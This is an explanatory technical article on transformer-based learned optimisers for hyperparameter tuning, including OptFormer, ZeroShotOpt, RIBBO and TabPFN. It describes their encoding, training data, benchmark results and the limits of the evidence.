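OptFormer's input begins with a description of the study. For the image classifier, the description includes the name "convnet on cifar10", the metric, the goal and the algorithm that chose the trials, which was random search. It then lists each setting's name, type and range.

The trials follow as whole numbers, such as 831 for the first learning rate, 0.0021238. Its position on the logarithmic range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² is

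(log₁₀ 0.0021238 + 6)/(−2 + 6) = (−2.6729 + 6)/4 = 0.8318

OptFormer multiplies the value by 1,000 and drops the fractional part to get the token. Neighbouring tokens stand for learning rates less than 1% apart, so the rounding loses almost no precision.

The software leaves the names of the settings out of the trials, because the description already gives them in the same order. It adds one separator before each score and one after it. A trial with D settings therefore takes D + 3 tokens, which is five for the classifier. A record of 100 such trials takes 584 tokens including the description, whereas the original file would take 8,221. The shorter record matters because a transformer's memory use grows with the square of the sequence length. During training, the part of the network that processes trials received at most 1,024 tokens, enough for 204 trials with two settings or 48 trials with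 18.

### One network, two predictions

OptFormer is an encoder-decoder transformer, in which the encoder reads the description and the decoder generates the trials token by token. Training maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

L = Σ wₙ · log P(token n | description, all earlier tokens)

The weight wₙ is 0 for separators and 1 for all other tokens, so the network gains nothing by predicting punctuation.

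The classifier's first trial adds a term for the learning rate, one for the update rule and one for the accuracy. To predict the learning rate and update rule well, the network has to imitate the optimiser that chose them. The accuracy came from training the classifier, so to predict it well, the same weights also have to capture how the accuracy of such classifiers depends on their settings.

The score prediction replaces a surrogate model. A plain Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution, while OptFormer gives each of 1,000 possible scores its own probability, so it can predict that a high learning rate will either work well or fail completely. It also does not need to be refitted after each trial, because the trial is added to its input. The time to compute a suggestion grows linearly with the number of trials, while for a typical Gaussian process method it grows with the cube of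 that number.

Scaling the scores is harder in a live search than in a finished study, because nobody yet knows what the best score will be. Chen and colleagues prepared the network for this by randomly shrinking and shifting the scores in the training studies. In a live search, the software places the worst score so far at 200 and the best at 800, which leaves room for better results. With accuracies of 0.695 and 0.716 so far, a token of 900 means an accuracy of 0.720, and the scale ends at 0.724. OptFormer therefore can't predict an improvement of more than a third of the range observed so far. If the next trial reaches 0.75, the software rescales the whole record.

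### The training data

The team trained OptFormer on three collections of studies:

| | Vizier database | HPO-B | BBOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | About 750,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Trials per study | 300 on average | 120 | 300 |
| Objectives | Real tuning jobs | Models fitted to real tuning results | Synthetic functions |
| Optimisers | Unlabelled mixture | Seven, each labelled | Seven, each labelled |

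Real studies make up less than 4% of the total. They cover about five years of Vizier's use, starting in 2017. Some had more than 10,000 trials, so the team kept only the first 300 of each.

For the other 20 million studies, the team ran seven optimisers on the two benchmarks and wrote the optimiser's name into each description. The seven were random search, two forms of grid search, hill climbing, regularised evolution, Eagle Strategy and Vizier's own Gaussian process method. Hill climbing and regularised evolution repeatedly alter one setting of a trial that did well. Eagle Strategy is closely related to the Firefly algorithm that Vizier uses internally.

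The team trained the 250-million-parameter network with Adam for up to a million steps. They shuffled the order of the settings in the training studies and randomly deleted text and ranges from the descriptions, which made the network less dependent on the order and the descriptions.

### Imitation, prediction and tuning

To test how well OptFormer imitated the seven optimisers, Chen and colleagues held back five BBOB functions, one from each group. They ran each optimiser on these functions, then ran OptFormer with that optimiser's name in the description. Changing the name alone changed how the network searched. After 100 trials, OptFormer's average result and the spread between its runs were close to the original's in nearly every case. The exception was on one function, where OptFormer did slightly worse than Vizier, the most complicated of the seven. Vizier was also the best of the seven,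 so the team had OptFormer imitate it in the tuning tests.

To test score prediction, the team sampled up to 200 random trials from a test function and had OptFormer predict the last score, given all the others. They measured the average log probability density the model assigned to the true score. On functions from the real-world data, OptFormer got 2.12 and a Gaussian process got 0.83. A difference of 1.29 on a log scale means that OptFormer typically assigned the true score about 3.6 times as much density. On HPO-B, OptFormer got 6.16 and the Gaussian process got 4.03.

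OptFormer also had a lower calibration error than the Gaussian process. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so predictions made with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. OptFormer's error was 1.11% on the real-world data, against 5.34% for the Gaussian process, and 1.89% on HPO-B, against 2.39%. The Gaussian process in these comparisons used a model definition from HEBO, the rival package, so the results don't show that OptFormer predicts better than Vizier's own surrogate.

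In the tuning tests, each method had 100 trials on 16 real-world functions and 86 HPO-B functions. When OptFormer simply sampled its next setting, it did worse than Vizier but roughly matched or slightly beat a simpler Gaussian process method and one of the transfer-learning methods.

After the team added a selection step, OptFormer beat every baseline, including Vizier, on both benchmarks. In this step, it sampled 100 candidate settings, predicted a score distribution for each, and tested the one with the highest expected improvement (EI). On HPO-B, it also beat three transfer-learning methods, which could not handle the differing search spaces of the real-world functions.

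For about half of the test functions, 100 trials took more tokens than the longest sequence the network was trained on, in some cases about twice as many. The version with EI still did well.

### Why imitation has a ceiling

Suppose that at a certain point in a search, the recorded optimisers chose Adam 70% of the time and SGD 30% of the time. If the network gives Adam a probability p, the average log-likelihood of its prediction is

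0.7·log p + 0.3·log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.7. The formula doesn't include the scores that followed each choice, so the result is the same even if SGD would have scored higher every time. A perfect copy is as good as the optimiser it copies, and copying errors usually make it worse. If the description names the best optimiser, the model can at best match that optimiser.

Selecting proposals by expected improvement (EI) can raise OptFormer's performance because it uses the network's score predictions. Vizier fits its surrogate only to the current study's trials, whereas OptFormer's predictions also draw on millions of earlier studies. OptFormer can therefore filter out a weak proposal that Vizier, with the same few trials, would have tested.

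How much this helps depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose 5% of the settings the copy proposes would beat the best score so far. Among 100 independent proposals, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a perfect predictor would almost always find an improvement. A predictor with no skill would pick one of the 100 at random and succeed 5% of the time, the same as with a single proposal.

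Since OptFormer predicts a probability for each score token, EI is a simple sum. Say the best score so far has the token 800, and a candidate has a 70% chance of scoring 760, a 20% chance of 820 and a 10% chance of 900. Its EI is 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 14 tokens.

Another way past the ceiling, besides selecting among candidates, is to change the training. ZeroShotOpt's training takes into account how far each recorded search fell short of the optimum.

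### Which parts of the system matter

Chen and colleagues retrained or altered OptFormer in several ways and compared the versions on HPO-B.

The network trained on HPO-B, the Vizier database and BBOB together did best. Among networks trained on only one of these, the HPO-B network did best, followed by the Vizier network and then the BBOB network, so data that resembled the test problems helped most. The Vizier network still matched the best transfer-learning method by the end of 100 trials.

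When the team removed the ranges of the settings and all text except the optimiser's name, plain OptFormer did about as well as before, but the version with EI got significantly worse. Text therefore seems to help OptFormer more with predicting scores than with imitating an optimiser. That makes sense, because a learning rate and a dropout rate behave differently, while an optimiser such as random search treats them alike.

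Choosing by expected improvement (EI) also improved the results when the 100 candidates came from random search, but candidates from OptFormer's imitation of Vizier gave better results. EI can only choose among the candidates it is given, and good combinations become rarer among random candidates as the number of settings grows.

All four acquisition functions tested beat plain OptFormer. Expected improvement did best, by a small margin. A version of upper confidence bound found good settings just as quickly at first but then levelled off.

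### How strong the evidence is

The 16 real-world test functions are reconstructions. The team could not rerun the original jobs, so they fitted a Gaussian process to each study and used its median prediction as the objective. This function always returns the same score for the same hyperparameters, and no training run on it ever diverges. The reconstruction doesn't obviously favour OptFormer, since an objective made by a Gaussian process should suit Vizier, which uses one as its surrogate. The test studies came from users who joined after February 2020, while all the training studies were older, so the same jobs were probably not in the training data.

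HPO-B raises a different concern, because fitted boosted-tree models supply the scores in both the training and test tasks. A network trained on ten million studies of such functions can learn quirks of the fitted models as well as the behaviour of real classifiers. The version trained only on Vizier records had no such advantage, and it matched the best transfer-learning method without clearly beating it. The full system's lead on HPO-B may therefore overstate its lead on real jobs. At least one of the competing transfer-learning methods was also a stripped-down version, because the team could not reproduce how the original chose its first trials.

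In the only test that used live training, OptFormer tuned the learning-rate schedule of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with ten runs per method. It matched or beat Vizier when it used either EI or Thompson sampling, a rule that ranks candidates by randomly drawn predictions. Chen and Song reported that the version with Thompson sampling did best on this task. A test on a set of small neural architectures gave a similar result. These tests suggest that OptFormer's advantage isn't just a product of fitted objectives, but one small image benchmark is weak evidence about other kinds of training.

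OptFormer also had fewer features than the service it competed with. It handled only one objective and did not support nested search spaces. It proposed one trial at a time, so an engineer with ten free machines could not use them all. The team described ways to add these features but didn't test them.

Anyone can inspect the code and regenerate the benchmark studies, but outsiders can't check the real-world results or retrain the full system without the Vizier records.

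### Planning several trials ahead

EI accounts for only the next trial. Planning further ahead with a Gaussian process takes a lot of computation, because each simulated result requires a new calculation and the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. With 64 options at each of five steps, there are more than a billion possible futures. OptFormer can simulate future trials by continuing to generate text. It proposes a setting, predicts the score, adds both to the record and continues as if the trial had happened.

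*Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer* tests this idea. For each of 100 candidates, the network generated a simulated search, usually five trials long. The team ranked the searches by their best predicted score, kept the top 50, took one setting from each, and used EI to choose among those settings.

On the real-world functions, the team got modestly better results than with ordinary EI when they chose either the setting with the best predicted score or the last setting in each simulated search. They gained almost nothing when they chose the candidate that the simulation had started from. One explanation they offer is that the later settings add variety because they are new, while the starting candidates all belong to the original hundred. If that is right, the benefit came mostly from more varied candidates, and the experiment is weak evidence that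 looking ahead helps.

The other results fit this reading. Replacing ordinary EI with the total expected improvement over the simulated searches, averaged over 64 simulations per candidate, brought no further gain. Simulations of ten trials gave worse results than simulations of two or five. Each simulated score feeds into the next prediction, so errors build up. The method helped little on BBOB, although the team had done only limited tuning there.

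### From choosing settings to predicting results

Several of the same researchers then built *OmniPred*, a 200-million-parameter network that predicts scores, as OptFormer does, but doesn't imitate tuning algorithms. Its input is one setting, together with the study's title and description. It never sees the earlier trials as a sequence, so it can learn from unfinished studies and nested search spaces. The Vizier database had roughly 70 million studies and 120 billion trials available for training, compared with the 750,000 studies that OptFormer used.

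OmniPred has no record to scale the scores against, so it has to write them as absolute numbers. It uses one token for the sign, one for each digit and one for the exponent, so 72.5 becomes +, 7, 2, 5, E−1, meaning 725 × 10⁻¹. An exponent that is off by one makes a prediction ten times too large or too small, so the team draws many predictions and takes the median. On a set of machine-learning studies, the median gave an average error of 15% of each study's score range, compared with 23% for the mean.

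One of the team's experiments measures what old tuning records are worth for a new problem. They took 1,000 studies that users had created after the team collected the training data, and compared several predictors:

| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| OmniPred, old studies only | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process, new study only | 0.42 |
| Random forest, new study only | 0.32 |
| OmniPred's architecture, new study only | 0.28 |
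| Small neural network, new study only | 0.25 |
| OmniPred, old studies and then the new one | 0.21 |

Old records were of little use on their own, but adding them to trials from the new study cut the network's error by a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21. That was only 0.04 lower than the error of the small neural network, which used no old records.

Much of what carries over between studies depends on the names of settings and options. When the team replaced these names with meaningless codes, the average error on the machine-learning studies rose from 0.15 to 0.43. The OptFormer team found a similar but weaker effect when they removed text from the descriptions. The team kept the trained networks private because someone might be able to reconstruct users' data from them.

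Later work applied the method beyond tuning. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) used it on Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, to predict how much work a cluster does for each unit of computing it uses. Google's simulator takes between one and 18 hours to produce one such result. A network with 60 million parameters, which reads the cluster's state as text, predicted the results with an average rank correlation of 0.9. Its mean squared error was a hundred times lower than that of methods that read tables, partly because text can include long, nested lists of jobs and machines that don't fit in a table.

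In *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), Akhauri, Song and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter network to read programs and predict their memory use, the speed of GPU code, and the accuracy that a neural network will reach after training, given a description of its architecture. On five collections of architectures, its predicted rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.46 with the true ones, which means it put about 73% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. A predictor like this could rule out weak designs before anyone uses computing time to train them, but it can't replace training runs.

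Other researchers have adopted parts of the approach. *LASER* (2025) uses language models to predict the running time and resource needs of jobs that check chip designs. *RELISH* (2026) adds a dedicated component for numerical prediction to a language model, although Akhauri and colleagues had argued that separate numerical outputs compress information too much and can do worse than generating the digits directly.

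### Whether Google uses OptFormer

Chen and colleagues write that Vizier has optimised some of Google's largest products and research efforts. OptFormer learned from the records of that work but did not do it. When Chen and Song presented OptFormer in August 2022, they still called Vizier Google's default platform, and they described a universal tuning interface built on OptFormer as a hope for the future.

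Neither of two later publications reports that OptFormer replaced Vizier's default algorithm or tuned any of Google's large models. The 2024 report on the default algorithm describes a Gaussian process method. In June 2025, Akhauri and colleagues wrote that Google regularly uses Vizier to tune the Borg scheduler, and that Vizier's Gaussian process limits the results because it accepts only tabular data. Google may use OptFormer internally without having said so, but its papers contain no evidence of that.

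OptFormer's published results are therefore one-off contributions. The only network it tuned in a live test was ResNet-50, which is about a tenth of its size. A closed loop would not be hard to set up, because Vizier stores every trial it suggests. If OptFormer served Vizier's users, its searches would be added to the database, and the team could train the next version on them. Where selection by EI had beaten the older optimisers, the new version would have better searches to imitate. None of the teams reports having tried this.

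## ZeroShotOpt: learning to do better than the recorded optimisers

A network trained by plain imitation copies weak choices as well as strong ones. OptFormer addresses this by having the user name a good optimiser. Another approach is to add each search's outcome to its record, so that the network learns which choices go with good outcomes. The user can then request a search that ends well without knowing which optimiser would produce it.

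*ZeroShotOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used *offline reinforcement learning* to train a single optimiser for problems with 2 to 20 continuous settings. Offline reinforcement learning means learning to make good decisions from a fixed set of records, with no new trials during training.

### Conditioning on regret

In ZeroShotOpt's training data, each record starts with the search's regret, which is how far its best result fell short of the best known result on the same problem. The network still learns to predict the next setting, as in behavioural cloning, but it receives the regret first. In a live search, the software sets the regret to zero at the start of the record, so the network predicts settings that fit a record with zero regret.

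In the earlier example, the recorded optimisers chose Adam 70% of the time and SGD 30% at one point in a search. Suppose half of the searches that chose SGD ended with a regret near zero, but only a tenth of those that chose Adam did. Out of 100 searches, 15 with SGD and 7 with Adam would end well, so SGD would account for 15/22, or 68%, of the good ones. A network conditioned on low regret would therefore choose SGD 68% of the time, compared with 30% for a plain copy of the optimisers.

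Conditioning changes how often the network makes each recorded choice, but it doesn't by itself add choices that no optimiser made. The regret labels are also noisy, since a search that happens to start near the optimum gets a low regret whatever it does next.

The technique comes from Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that learned control tasks from records labelled with the reward still to come. Two other systems, Algorithm Distillation and RIBBO, appeared between Decision Transformer and ZeroShotOpt.

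### Algorithm Distillation: learning from records of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many small tasks and saved every action and reward in order, from the first poor attempts to near-perfect play. In one task, Dark Room, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid knows only its own position and must find an invisible goal square within 20 steps. The team then trained a transformer to predict the next action in the saved records, without using outcome labels.

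The transformer's weights stayed fixed after training, but its play on a new task still improved from one attempt to the next because its input included its earlier attempts. In a harder version with an invisible key and door, it came close to the best possible score even though it had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible layouts. A network trained only on expert play failed to improve in most of the environments, because expert records contain no learning to imitate. The transformer learned a near-optimal method only when its input was long enough to cover two to four attempts.

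The transformer needed fewer steps than the algorithm it had learned from. In the Dark Room tasks, that algorithm ran 100 agents in parallel, and the team saved a separate record for each one. Each agent benefited from what the other 99 found, so progress within each record was unusually fast. The transformer reproduced that pace without other agents. In another test, the source algorithm ran only one agent, and the team kept every tenth episode of its record. The transformer again learned faster than the source algorithm.

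Both gains came from how the team prepared the records. The transformer was faster than the algorithm it learned from, but its final score was slightly lower.

Long records are the method's main difficulty. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) points out that a learning history can run to millions of steps, which a transformer needs a great deal of computation to process. It uses Mamba instead, a kind of network that handles long sequences with less computation. A search with 50 trials, however, is short enough for an ordinary transformer.

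### RIBBO: a label for the trials still to come

Song, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied outcome labels to black-box optimisation in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*. Their system, RIBBO, learned from seven optimisers, including random search, Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement (EI), and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly adjusts the distribution it draws new settings from.

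RIBBO's label is *regret-to-go*, the total shortfall of the remaining trials. If the optimum is 1.0 and a search scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the shortfalls are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The label is then 0.7 before the first trial, 0.3 after it, 0.1 after the second and 0 after the third.

In a live search the later scores are unknown, so RIBBO sets the newest label to 0 and adds the latest shortfall to all the earlier labels. After three trials the labels are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, as in a recorded search that ended there. If the software instead started with a label of 0 and subtracted each shortfall, the label after the first trial would be −0.4, a value that never occurs in the training data. Calculating the shortfalls requires the value of the optimum, which an engineer with a new problem doesn't know. For the training records, the team used the best value observed.

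The tests covered five BBOB functions with ten settings each, two tuning problems from HPO-B, and a 60-setting route-planning problem for a rover. RIBBO matched or beat the best of the seven optimisers on six of the eight problems. The exceptions were the rover problem and the simpler tuning problem, a support vector machine with three settings. On the rover problem, RIBBO came second to Bayesian optimisation, which was so slow that the team had recorded it on only 50 functions instead of 300.

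Bayesian optimisation, Eagle Strategy and CMA-ES each led on at least one problem, and RIBBO did well without the user having to choose between them. A model trained only to imitate the same records did worse than RIBBO on every problem except the support vector machine. When the team requested a higher regret, the searches had a higher regret, so the regret label affected the search.

RIBBO also beat a simplified OptFormer that imitated Eagle Strategy. But this version had neither the text descriptions nor the selection by EI that gave the original its best results.

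RIBBO may have beaten all seven optimisers on some problems because of its training data rather than because it searches better. It was trained on shifted and rescaled versions of the test functions, so it could learn their general shape, while the seven optimisers started each problem from scratch. Song and colleagues also trained RIBBO on four of the BBOB families and tested it on the fifth, and they report that it still did well.

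### ZeroShotOpt's 19 million searches

Each RIBBO network handles a fixed number of settings. Meindl and colleagues wanted one network that would work on new problems without retraining, which required more varied data. They generated 1.6 million artificial functions, each by fitting a Gaussian process, with one of 78 types of kernel, to random values at random points in the search space. Half a million of these functions have two settings, and there are 50,000 for each number of settings from 5 to 20.

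The team ran 12 variants of Bayesian optimisation on every function, combining six acquisition functions with two kernels. The acquisition functions included EI, upper confidence bound and joint entropy search, which chooses the trial expected to reveal most about the optimum's location and value. Each search began with 10 random trials, and the optimiser chose the next 40. The 19.2 million searches took about 150,000 CPU-hours, roughly three times what Klein and colleagues used for their open dataset.

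Lower scores are better on these functions. The regret label is

R = √((b − b*)/(m − b*))

where b is the best value the search found, b* is the best that any of the 12 variants found on that function, and m is the median of the initial random trials. If m is 10, b* is 2 and b is 4, then R = √(2/8) = 0.5. The square root spreads out the small values, so that a search that closed 99% of the gap has a label of 0.1 and one that closed all of it has a label of 0. Unlike RIBBO, ZeroShotOpt uses one label for the whole search. The team saw no need to update it, because the record already includes the score of every trial.

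The network has 200 million parameters and took about three days to train on four H100 graphics processors. Like OptFormer, it predicts both the next setting and its score, and it divides each range into 2,000 steps.

### One step of a search

The user first tests ten random settings. The software then writes a regret of zero and the number of steps to come, say 40, followed by the ten trials. Each new trial goes like this:

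1. The network generates four proposals in parallel, one coordinate at a time. For each coordinate it gives a probability to every one of the 2,000 steps. The software draws from the most likely ones that together hold 90% of the probability.
2. The network predicts a score distribution for each of the four proposals.
3. The software calculates the EI of each and picks the highest.
4. The user tests that setting, and the software adds the result to the record.

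OptFormer chose among 100 proposals, while ZeroShotOpt chooses among four. If 5% of proposals would improve on the best result so far, a set of four has only a 19% chance of containing at least one of them. ZeroShotOpt therefore depends more on the quality of each proposal.

Like OptFormer, ZeroShotOpt needs a provisional scale for the scores of a live search. On this scale, 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst. ZeroShotOpt places the best score so far at 0.5 when the search begins, which leaves half the scale for improvements, and gradually moves it to 0.1 by the end. This rule worked best of the three the team tried.

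### Results

The team tested ZeroShotOpt on three sets of problems: new functions from its own generator, the standard test functions in BBOB and VLSE combined, and HPO-B. The table gives normalised scores after 50 trials, where higher is better, with ranks in brackets. Ranks are out of 16 methods on the synthetic functions and 17 on HPO-B, where the fine-tuned network is included.

| Method | Generated functions | BBOB and VLSE | HPO-B |
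|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShotOpt | 0.647 (1) | 0.881 (1) | 0.885 (8) |
| Log EI, Matérn kernel | 0.629 (2) | 0.878 (2) | 0.900 (5) |
| EI, Matérn kernel | 0.604 (5) | 0.878 (2) | 0.866 (11) |
| Joint entropy search, Matérn kernel | 0.518 (10) | 0.804 (11) | 0.915 (1) |
| CMA-ES | 0.442 (15) | 0.827 (10) | 0.740 (17) |
| ZeroShotOpt, fine-tuned | – | – | 0.913 (2) |

On BBOB and VLSE, ZeroShotOpt is effectively tied with the two best variants of Bayesian optimisation. Its lead is 0.003, the same as the standard deviation of its score across five sets of runs. Its lead on the generated functions is clearer, at 0.018 with standard deviations of about 0.01, but it was trained on functions of this kind.

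On HPO-B, the original network ranked eighth. After Meindl and colleagues trained it further on searches from HPO-B's training problems, it rose to second, slightly behind joint entropy search. That result is no longer zero-shot, and the competing methods had no such training.

Joint entropy search was the best choice on HPO-B but one of the weaker ones on the synthetic functions, and an engineer with a new problem would not know which result to expect. A general optimiser would therefore be useful, and ZeroShotOpt was in the top half on all three benchmarks.

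ZeroShotOpt is also faster than log EI with a Matérn kernel, the variant that came closest to it. On an H100, ZeroShotOpt takes 0.4 to 5.6 seconds per evaluation, depending on the number of settings, while log EI takes 31 to 93. Joint entropy search takes about two seconds, so it is faster than ZeroShotOpt when there are 20 settings. If each trial is a five-hour training run, though, even 93 seconds adds only 0.5% to the time.

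The team also compared ZeroShotOpt with OptFormer on BBOB functions with up to ten settings. ZeroShotOpt did better, even though OptFormer's training data included most of the BBOB functions. The results varied widely, and the comparison used only one instance of each function at each size because OptFormer ran very slowly on the team's hardware.

### Better than the recorded optimisers, or as good as the best of them?

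A regret of zero is defined as matching the best of the 12 variants on a given function, and no value of the label represents doing better. A network that followed the label perfectly would search each function as well as the best variant for that function, which would be enough to put it at the top of the table.

ZeroShotOpt's average of 0.881 on BBOB and VLSE doesn't show that the network ever searches better than the optimisers it learned from, because an optimiser can have the highest average without being the best on any function. Suppose variant A scores 0.9 on one test function and 0.7 on another, and variant B scores 0.7 and 0.9. Both average 0.8. An optimiser that scores 0.85 on both functions would rank first, although A beats it on the first function and B beats it on the second.

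The network might still do better than the recorded optimisers, because it could begin a search as one variant would and continue it as another would, which none of them did. Selecting candidates by expected improvement (EI) could also help, as it did for OptFormer.

To test whether ZeroShotOpt does better than the recorded optimisers, the team could compare it on every function with the best variant for that function, giving all methods the same ten starting points. Taking the best of 12 runs would be unfair to ZeroShotOpt, because the best run benefits from luck. The team could avoid this by running each variant many times, using half the runs to pick the best variant for each function and the other half to score it. ZeroShotOpt would have exceeded the recorded optimisers if its average score were higher than the average of these picks.

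A second experiment would train the network on a single variant's searches. Any lead over that variant could not come from choosing among variants, so it would have to come from something else, such as the selection step or what the network had learned about the functions.

Meindl and colleagues report neither experiment. They describe ZeroShotOpt as generally matching or beating the best variants, and list going beyond those methods as a goal for future work. The published results are consistent with an optimiser that does about as well as a well-chosen variant, without the user having to choose one.

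Whether the network can beat the recorded optimisers matters if its own searches become training data for its successor. If it only picked the best existing method for each problem, its searches would be no better than those already recorded. If it sometimes beat all 12 variants, its searches on those problems would become the new zero-regret examples, which the successor could learn to imitate.

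### Learning when to trust a cheap signal

The recurrent optimiser of 2016 needed no recorded searches, and neither does a newer network named FICBO. Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski (2026, *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback*) let FICBO make its own choices on synthetic problems, and training made a choice more likely if it led to larger improvements than usual. Because FICBO doesn't learn by imitating other optimisers, their performance doesn't limit its own.

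FICBO also receives a hint about every candidate from a source that takes little compute, such as a rough simulator. In tuning, a short training run could provide a hint about a long one. In the synthetic training problems, some hints were accurate and others were noisy, biased or mostly irrelevant. The network had to infer which kind it had received by comparing the hints with the measured scores.

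Two of the tests searched a pool of 300 wing profiles for the one with the best ratio of lift to drag. In the first, the hint was the same ratio from a less accurate simulator. In the second, the hint was the lift alone, which is misleading because the profiles with the most lift can have a lot of drag. The table gives the total regret over 30 trials, where lower is better. The two versions of FICBO differ in the kinds of unreliable hint they saw in training.

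| Method | Less accurate simulator | Lift only |
|---|---|---|
| FICBO, mixture version | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| FICBO, additive version | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| EI weighted by the hint on a fixed schedule | 0.10 | 7.8 |
| Always following the hint | 0.02 | 24.2 |
| Random search | 12.7 | 12.7 |

FICBO's top five candidates stayed almost the same as the hint's throughout the search when the hint was accurate, but the overlap disappeared within a few trials when it was misleading. This ability to drop a misleading hint depended on the training problems. When Blumer and colleagues based the training hints on the full objective, the network's regret in the lift-only test rose to 24.6, about as bad as always following the hint.

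The tests had at most three settings and a fixed list of candidates. FICBO also had trouble with a hint that varied smoothly but ranked the candidates wrongly across the whole search space. Its training problems did not cover this kind of error well.

### How much of the history a learned optimiser uses

A learned optimiser can perform well without making much use of the history it receives. In *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026) tested this on JEPA-PS, a small network that proposes parameters for simple controllers, such as one that must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart (CartPole). They altered the history the network received but left the real evaluations unchanged.

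On CartPole, the network reached an average best score of 411 with the full history and 319 with only the best trial so far, a drop of 22%. Shuffling the scores among the trials reduced the result by 17%, and reversing the trial order reduced it by 14%. On MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill, removing everything but the best trial made almost no difference.

The researchers suggest that history helps more on smooth problems, where better scores tend to lie closer to the optimum. Across seven tasks, the benefit of history correlated at 0.738 with a measure of this property. The paper's abstract gives 0.112 for this correlation, but the values in its table support the higher number. Without CartPole, the correlation falls to about 0.50, which is weak evidence from only six tasks. A benefit of zero could mean that the best trial contains all the useful information or that the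 search made no progress either way.

JEPA-PS is more useful as a test case than as an optimiser. Debnath and Roy Choudhury found no setting where it had an advantage over CMA-ES. In a separate CartPole comparison, a simple method that repeatedly samples around its best results reached the maximum score of 500 in every run, while JEPA-PS averaged 366.

JEPA-PS receives a target score, which plays a similar part to the requested regret in ZeroShotOpt. Setting this target to zero, to a random value or to the worst score seen so far made no measurable difference to the final result on CartPole, whereas removing the scores from the history reduced it by 35%. JEPA-PS learned from random trials instead of labelled searches, so the finding may not apply to ZeroShotOpt. Meindl and colleagues could check by requesting a regret of 0.5 instead of zero. If the searches turned out equally good, the regret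 label would not explain ZeroShotOpt's performance.

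## TabPFN: optimising without any recorded runs

OptFormer, RIBBO and ZeroShotOpt all learned from trajectories, which take years to collect or a lot of computation to generate. TabPFN is a network that makes predictions from tables, and its developers did not train it on optimisation runs. Two Amazon researchers later used it to choose hyperparameters, and it did about as well as several methods built for the job. This raises the question of whether a learned optimiser needs trajectories.

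### How a prior-data fitted network learns

TabPFN is a *prior-data fitted network* (PFN), a type of transformer that Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced. A PFN reads some inputs and outputs of an unknown function and predicts the output for a new input. It learns to do this on artificial functions from a *prior*, which here means a program that generates random functions. Training repeats these steps:

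1. Draw a function from the prior, for example a random curve from a Gaussian process.
2. Pick inputs at random and compute their outputs, which gives a small table.
3. Hide the outputs in some of the rows.
4. Have the network predict a probability distribution for each hidden output, using the complete rows.
5. Add up −log p for the true outputs, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.
6. Discard the table and start again with a new function.

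None of these steps involves a search. The inputs are random, so the tables contain no choices to imitate.

Suppose that many training tables look like the image classifier's first two trials, and that the hidden score at some third learning rate is above 0.72 in 70% of them. The network then learns to predict a 70% chance of a score above 0.72, just as an imitator learns to copy how often the optimisers made each choice. For a predictor this is correct, because Bayes' rule gives the same probability under this prior. The training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence, which measures how far the network's predicted distribution is from the exact Bayesian one. Reducing the loss therefore brings the network closer to Bayesian prediction, but only for the prior it trained on.

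The network receives no information about the order of a study's trials, so shuffling them doesn't change its predictions. It outputs a probability for each of a set of score ranges, which are chosen to be equally likely under the prior.

The team tested the method on Gaussian processes with fixed settings, where the exact answer is known, and its predictions were almost indistinguishable from that answer. When the kernel's parameters were unknown, the network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations did, and it was more than 200 times faster. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for a different statistical problem, where a pretrained transformer stayed very close to the exact Bayesian estimator for its training distribution.

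### PFNs4BO: replacing the Gaussian process

*PFNs4BO* (Müller, Feurer and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Gaussian process with such a network and leaves the rest of Bayesian optimisation unchanged. The acquisition function is still expected improvement (EI), a hand-written formula that the software can calculate exactly from the bars. At each step, the software scores 100,000 random candidates, improves the best 100 by gradient ascent and tests the one with the highest EI. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

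When the network simply replaces the Gaussian process, it performs about as well. In a test on 1,000 artificial functions with ten settings, drawn from the prior that both methods assumed, the network found the better result 171 times, the Gaussian process did so 169 times, and they tied 660 times.

The benefit is that the prior can include properties that are awkward to express in a kernel. In the best version, for example, 30% of the inputs to the training functions had no effect on the score, as often happens with real hyperparameters. This version beat all five baselines on HPO-B, including HEBO. It also beat HEBO on a benchmark of large neural networks, but on a third benchmark, with the usual starting points, it matched HEBO or fell slightly behind. Real tuning results still had some influence, because the team used seven separate HPO-B search spaces to choose the prior's settings.

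Müller and colleagues also compared their network with two versions of OptFormer on HPO-B. OptFormer was strong in the first few trials but soon lost its advantage. The researchers think the early lead came from the names of the hyperparameters, which only OptFormer could use. A model can learn from names without learning from trajectories, as OmniPred does, so the early lead is not good evidence that training on trajectories helps.

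### TabPFN v2: a general model for tables

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN v2, which applies the same training to tables of any kind. An optimisation study fits this format if each trial is a row, each setting is a column and the score is the column to predict.

A program generates the training tables from random causal graphs. It feeds noise into each graph and transforms the noise along each connection with a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories. It then picks some points in the graph as columns and another as the target. The program generated about 100 million tables, some with missing values and irrelevant columns. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics processors. The network is meant for tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

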